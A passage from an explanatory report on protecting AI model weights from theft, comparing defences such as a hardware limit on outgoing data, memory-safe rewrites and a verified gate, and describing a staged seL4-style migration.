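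| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Perhaps 3–6 months | Fast theft of the weights over the network | Keys, small secrets and physical theft |
| Rewriting exposed code in a memory-safe language | Perhaps 3–12 months per component | Bounds errors and similar flaws | Logic errors and data sent to the wrong place |
| Verified gate | Perhaps 9–14 months | Bugs that let software get around the gate's rules | Whatever the rules allow |

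Only the time estimate for the SL3 controls comes from a published source. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a laboratory can introduce gradually to counter 31 of the easier ways to steal weights. A laboratory that hasn't introduced these controls should start with them, because a proof about the gate won't stop a thief who can use an ordinary employee's password.

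The limit on outgoing data probably offers the most protection for the least effort. It needs no proof about the AI stack and no help from NVIDIA. But the laboratory has to find every route out of the protected network, including backups and remote maintenance, and move bulk transfers inside that network. The SL5 Standard would also have laboratories test the limit regularly by trying to smuggle data out.

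Memory-safe rewrites make the most sense for small programs that read untrusted input, such as a checkpoint loader. Rewriting PyTorch or a GPU driver would take far longer, and confinement already limits the harm either could do.

Once the hardware limit is in place, verifying the gate adds less than it might seem, because the hardware alone can prevent a fast theft of the weights. Verification is worthwhile if the laboratory also relies on the gate's finer rules about format and timing, for instance to stop a small secret from leaking in a message the hardware would allow.

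A laboratory could then move towards the full design in stages. Robbie VanVossen of DornerWorks describes this approach for satellites in the seL4 Foundation's abstracts. Engineers first run all the old software in a single virtual machine on seL4, then move one program at a time into its own protected component. The satellite has a complete working system at every stage. A laboratory could likewise start with its whole serving stack in one compartment behind the gate, move out the decryption key and then the loader, and pause between steps for as long as it needed.
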